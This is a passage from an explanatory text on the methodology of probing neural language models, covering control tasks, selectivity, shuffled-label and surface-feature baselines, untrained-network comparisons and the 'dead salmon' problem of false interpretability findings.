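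Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers also suggests that selectivity depends on the model as well as the probe. A linear probe reached 97.2% on real tags in ELMo's first layer and 96.6% in the second, but its accuracy on random tags fell from 71.2% to 65.2%. Hewitt and Liang took this as a sign that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so probes there have to rely more on other information. The dependence on the model is informative when comparing layers, but it becomes a problem when a researcher treats selectivity as a property of the probe alone.

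Selectivity can be negative for a property that the model does represent. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* reports negative selectivity at every stage of training for two measures of a word's place in its sentence's grammatical structure. The random labels depended only on the word, which the probe could easily identify, while the real labels depended on context. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, which made the trend more useful than the sign.

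The two tests in Li and colleagues' table also give conflicting results for prompting. It has the lowest selectivity of the three probes, which would make it the worst, but it also does worst on the untrained network, which they take as evidence that it learns little by itself. But prompting relies on the network to perform the task, so it may fail on random parameters because the network is useless, not because the method learns little. Li and colleagues mention a similar explanation.

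The control task can still catch bad probes. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports multilayer probes for the colour of an object, scored by whether the right answer was among their top ten. The probes scored at least 0.82 on all six models, but the control probes did as well or better (in one Llama model, 0.882 for the control and 0.824 for the real task). There were only about eight colours, so a probe could put all of them in its top ten without any information about the object.

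### Random labels by position

A control task is most useful when its random labels follow the shortcut the researcher suspects. In part-of-speech probing, that shortcut is word identity. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) suspected that the shortcut was position in the text.

Researchers copied activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a run where the same model had to answer immediately. They labeled an activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't, and trained linear probes to predict this label from the activation. Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting an activation's position and predicting the usual success rate for that position.

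The first control gives all activations at a position the same random label. The second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between activation and label. The table shows the average AUROC over 25 reasoning tasks.

| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
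| Real labels shuffled within positions | 0.552 | 0.532 |

Mean selectivity was 0.221 for LLaMA and 0.197 for Qwen against the first control, and 0.284 and 0.263 against the second. The second control is the better test of the suspected shortcut because it shows how much the real success rates at each position help a probe, and they help little. Selectivity against the second control was positive for all 50 probes, although it was only 0.042 for one task in Qwen.

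Shuffling labels within positions also breaks the link between the label and the question, so a probe that only detected easy questions would pass this control too. The researchers tested each probe on questions it had not seen, but signs of an easy question could also appear in new ones. Shuffling the labels within each question would test for this, because it preserves the question's success rate.

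### The best classifier without the model

Sometimes the suspected shortcut is any difference between two sets of texts, rather than a single variable. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) studies probes used to detect benchmark questions in a model's training data. Such a probe separates suspect questions from reference questions that were probably not in the training data. If the two sets differ in topic or style, the probe can separate them without detecting any memory of the questions.

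Braun uses random labels to check the procedure for leaks, and adds the strongest possible classifier based on surface differences. This classifier uses token embeddings, short character sequences, simple statistics such as length and punctuation, and measures of how well a different model predicts the text. None of these inputs come from the computation of the model under test.

On WikiMIA, a dataset whose "seen" texts are older than its "unseen" ones, this classifier had an accuracy of about 0.86. A probe that separates the two sets is therefore not evidence of memorisation, and Braun's procedure gives no verdict. On four comparisons between training and validation texts from the Pile, a large public corpus, the classifier scored between 0.49 and 0.52, which is chance level.

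The difference between a probe's accuracy and a surface classifier's is not a reliable measure of memory. Braun computed this difference on simulated data with no memorised items, and the rate of false detections rose from 3% to 99% as the number of surface features grew from 96 to 1,200. The extra features made the surface classifier harder to fit, so its accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570 and the difference grew. Adding surface features as a precaution could therefore produce a false result.

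Braun's solution is to compare the probe's accuracy between layers, using weights w that add up to zero. If a is the accuracy at a layer and c is the control accuracy, then

Σ w(a − c) = Σ wa − c Σ w = Σ wa

and the control cancels. But surface differences can also be easier to read in some layers than in others. To correct for this, Braun splits the reference questions into two groups that differ on the surface and subtracts their profile across layers. On a model trained with deliberately inserted test questions, this correction proved noisier than the distribution expected by chance. Allowing for the noise raised the only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

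### What passes through an untrained network

An untrained network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the text. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a random square matrix R. Such a matrix almost always has an inverse, so for any linear probe w on the input there is an equally good one on the output:

w · x = (R⁻ᵀw) · (Rx)

where R⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. Real layers also apply non-linear functions and mix in information from other words, so some of the information becomes harder to read, but much of it survives.

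*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports that a method for finding features in activations scored between 0.60 and 0.68 on three untrained models and between 0.76 and 0.84 on the trained versions, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the untrained scores to similarities between input embeddings that pass through the random weights.

Shuffled labels can't detect an effect that also appears without training, because shuffling destroys the link between text and label that an untrained network preserves. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) studies probes for memorised text. Its accuracy with shuffled labels stayed near 0.5, but the average accuracy gap it uses to measure the effect was 0.188 in an untrained Pythia-70M, more than half of the trained model's 0.323. The two networks differed more clearly in where the effect appeared. It was strongest in the first layer of the untrained network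 and gone by the last, while in the trained network it peaked at the fourth.

A single untrained copy is a weak baseline because another set of random parameters may give a different result. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models for brain recordings, found that the scores of two untrained copies of the same model differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115 (0.857 against 0.741). Many trained models did not beat their untrained copies by more than that.

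### The dead salmon test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has similar problems.

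Their smallest example uses a BERT model with entirely random parameters. They gave it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens. Several principal components correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance.

The averaging suggests why. Even random embeddings give each word its own vector e. If the later layers changed nothing, the probe's score for a sentence would be, apart from a constant,

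score = Σ (share of the sentence's tokens that are word v) × (w · eᵥ)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. This is a classifier based on word counts, with a weight of w · eᵥ for each word. It can learn that "awful" is a bad sign from the labels alone. The random layers distort the word vectors but probably leave enough of this information for the probe to use.

Méloux and colleagues propose comparing the trained network with many randomised copies. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on each copy and ranks the trained network's score among theirs, which gives a p-value in the same way as for random directions in steering. The authors tried it with 100 copies on three tasks:

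- For sentiment, they used 1,000 IMDb sentences. Every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat random guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the randomised copies. The later layers did show a growing advantage.
- For parts of speech, they used 500 sentences from a news dataset. Only BERT's middle layers beat the randomised copies significantly.
- For the latitude and longitude of places, they used Pythia-160M and kept its trained embeddings in the randomised copies. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The final layers of the trained model were clearly better than that.

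Randomising all of a network's weights shows whether training helped at all. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest, as in the third task, shows whether the later layers add anything to the embeddings.

With this many sentences, the sentiment probe had no detectable advantage on the trained network, but BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The amount of training data can matter a lot. Hewitt and Liang describe a 2018 study by Zhang and Bowman in which trained and untrained networks gave almost equal accuracy for parts of speech. When the researchers reduced the probe's training data, the trained network did clearly better. With plentiful examples, a probe can learn the task word by word, which hides the benefit of a better representation. In the EEG study, however, cutting the labels to 10% revealed no such advantage.

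Méloux and colleagues also distinguish estimation error from a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim based on it. The salmon was a case of estimation error, which a correction for multiple tests could remove. The probe on the untrained BERT is mostly a case of mismatch. Its accuracy may be a good estimate of how well a probe can predict sentiment from those activations, but it doesn't show that the network learned about sentiment. Using more sentences would only make the estimate more precise. The claim about learning requires measuring how much more accurate the probe is on the trained network than on an untrained one.

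The same distinction matters for gradient probes. In an untrained model, as in the untrained classification head described earlier, the output gradient depends almost entirely on the target word. A probe could therefore probably separate "der" from "die" even if the model had learned no German, but identity pairs would reveal that the probe was relying on the target word.

### A probe that passes three controls and fails a fourth

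Suppose a researcher trains a sentiment probe on film reviews, and all the favourable reviews happen to be of comedies and all the unfavourable ones of horror films. The model has learned to recognise genres, and the probe reads genre instead of sentiment. The neutral inputs are plot summaries that express no opinion.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| New reviews from the same two groups | 97% accuracy |
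| Shuffled labels | 50% accuracy |
| Untrained network | 78% accuracy |
| Classifier based on surface features | 85% accuracy |
| Neutral summaries of comedies | mean score +0.9 |
| Neutral summaries of horror films | mean score −0.9 |

The probe beats shuffled labels because genre predicts the labels in this dataset. It beats the untrained network because training has made genre easier to read, for instance from a title or a plot with no obvious horror words. It beats the surface classifier for the same reason, although the 85% should worry the researcher. Only the neutral summaries show that the probe responds to the wrong feature, and an overall mean would hide this because the two genres would cancel out.

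A different probe could pass the neutral test and fail the others. Suppose it responds only to the words "wonderful" and "awful". Plot summaries rarely contain either word, so they score close to zero. But an untrained network also preserves these words, so a probe trained on it might do just as well. The first probe could still be useful for detecting opinions, but its accuracy would not be evidence that the model had learned what an opinion is.

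Different controls can give conflicting results in practice too. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports two layers where the results beat shuffled labels but not random directions, and does not count them as evidence of a signal.
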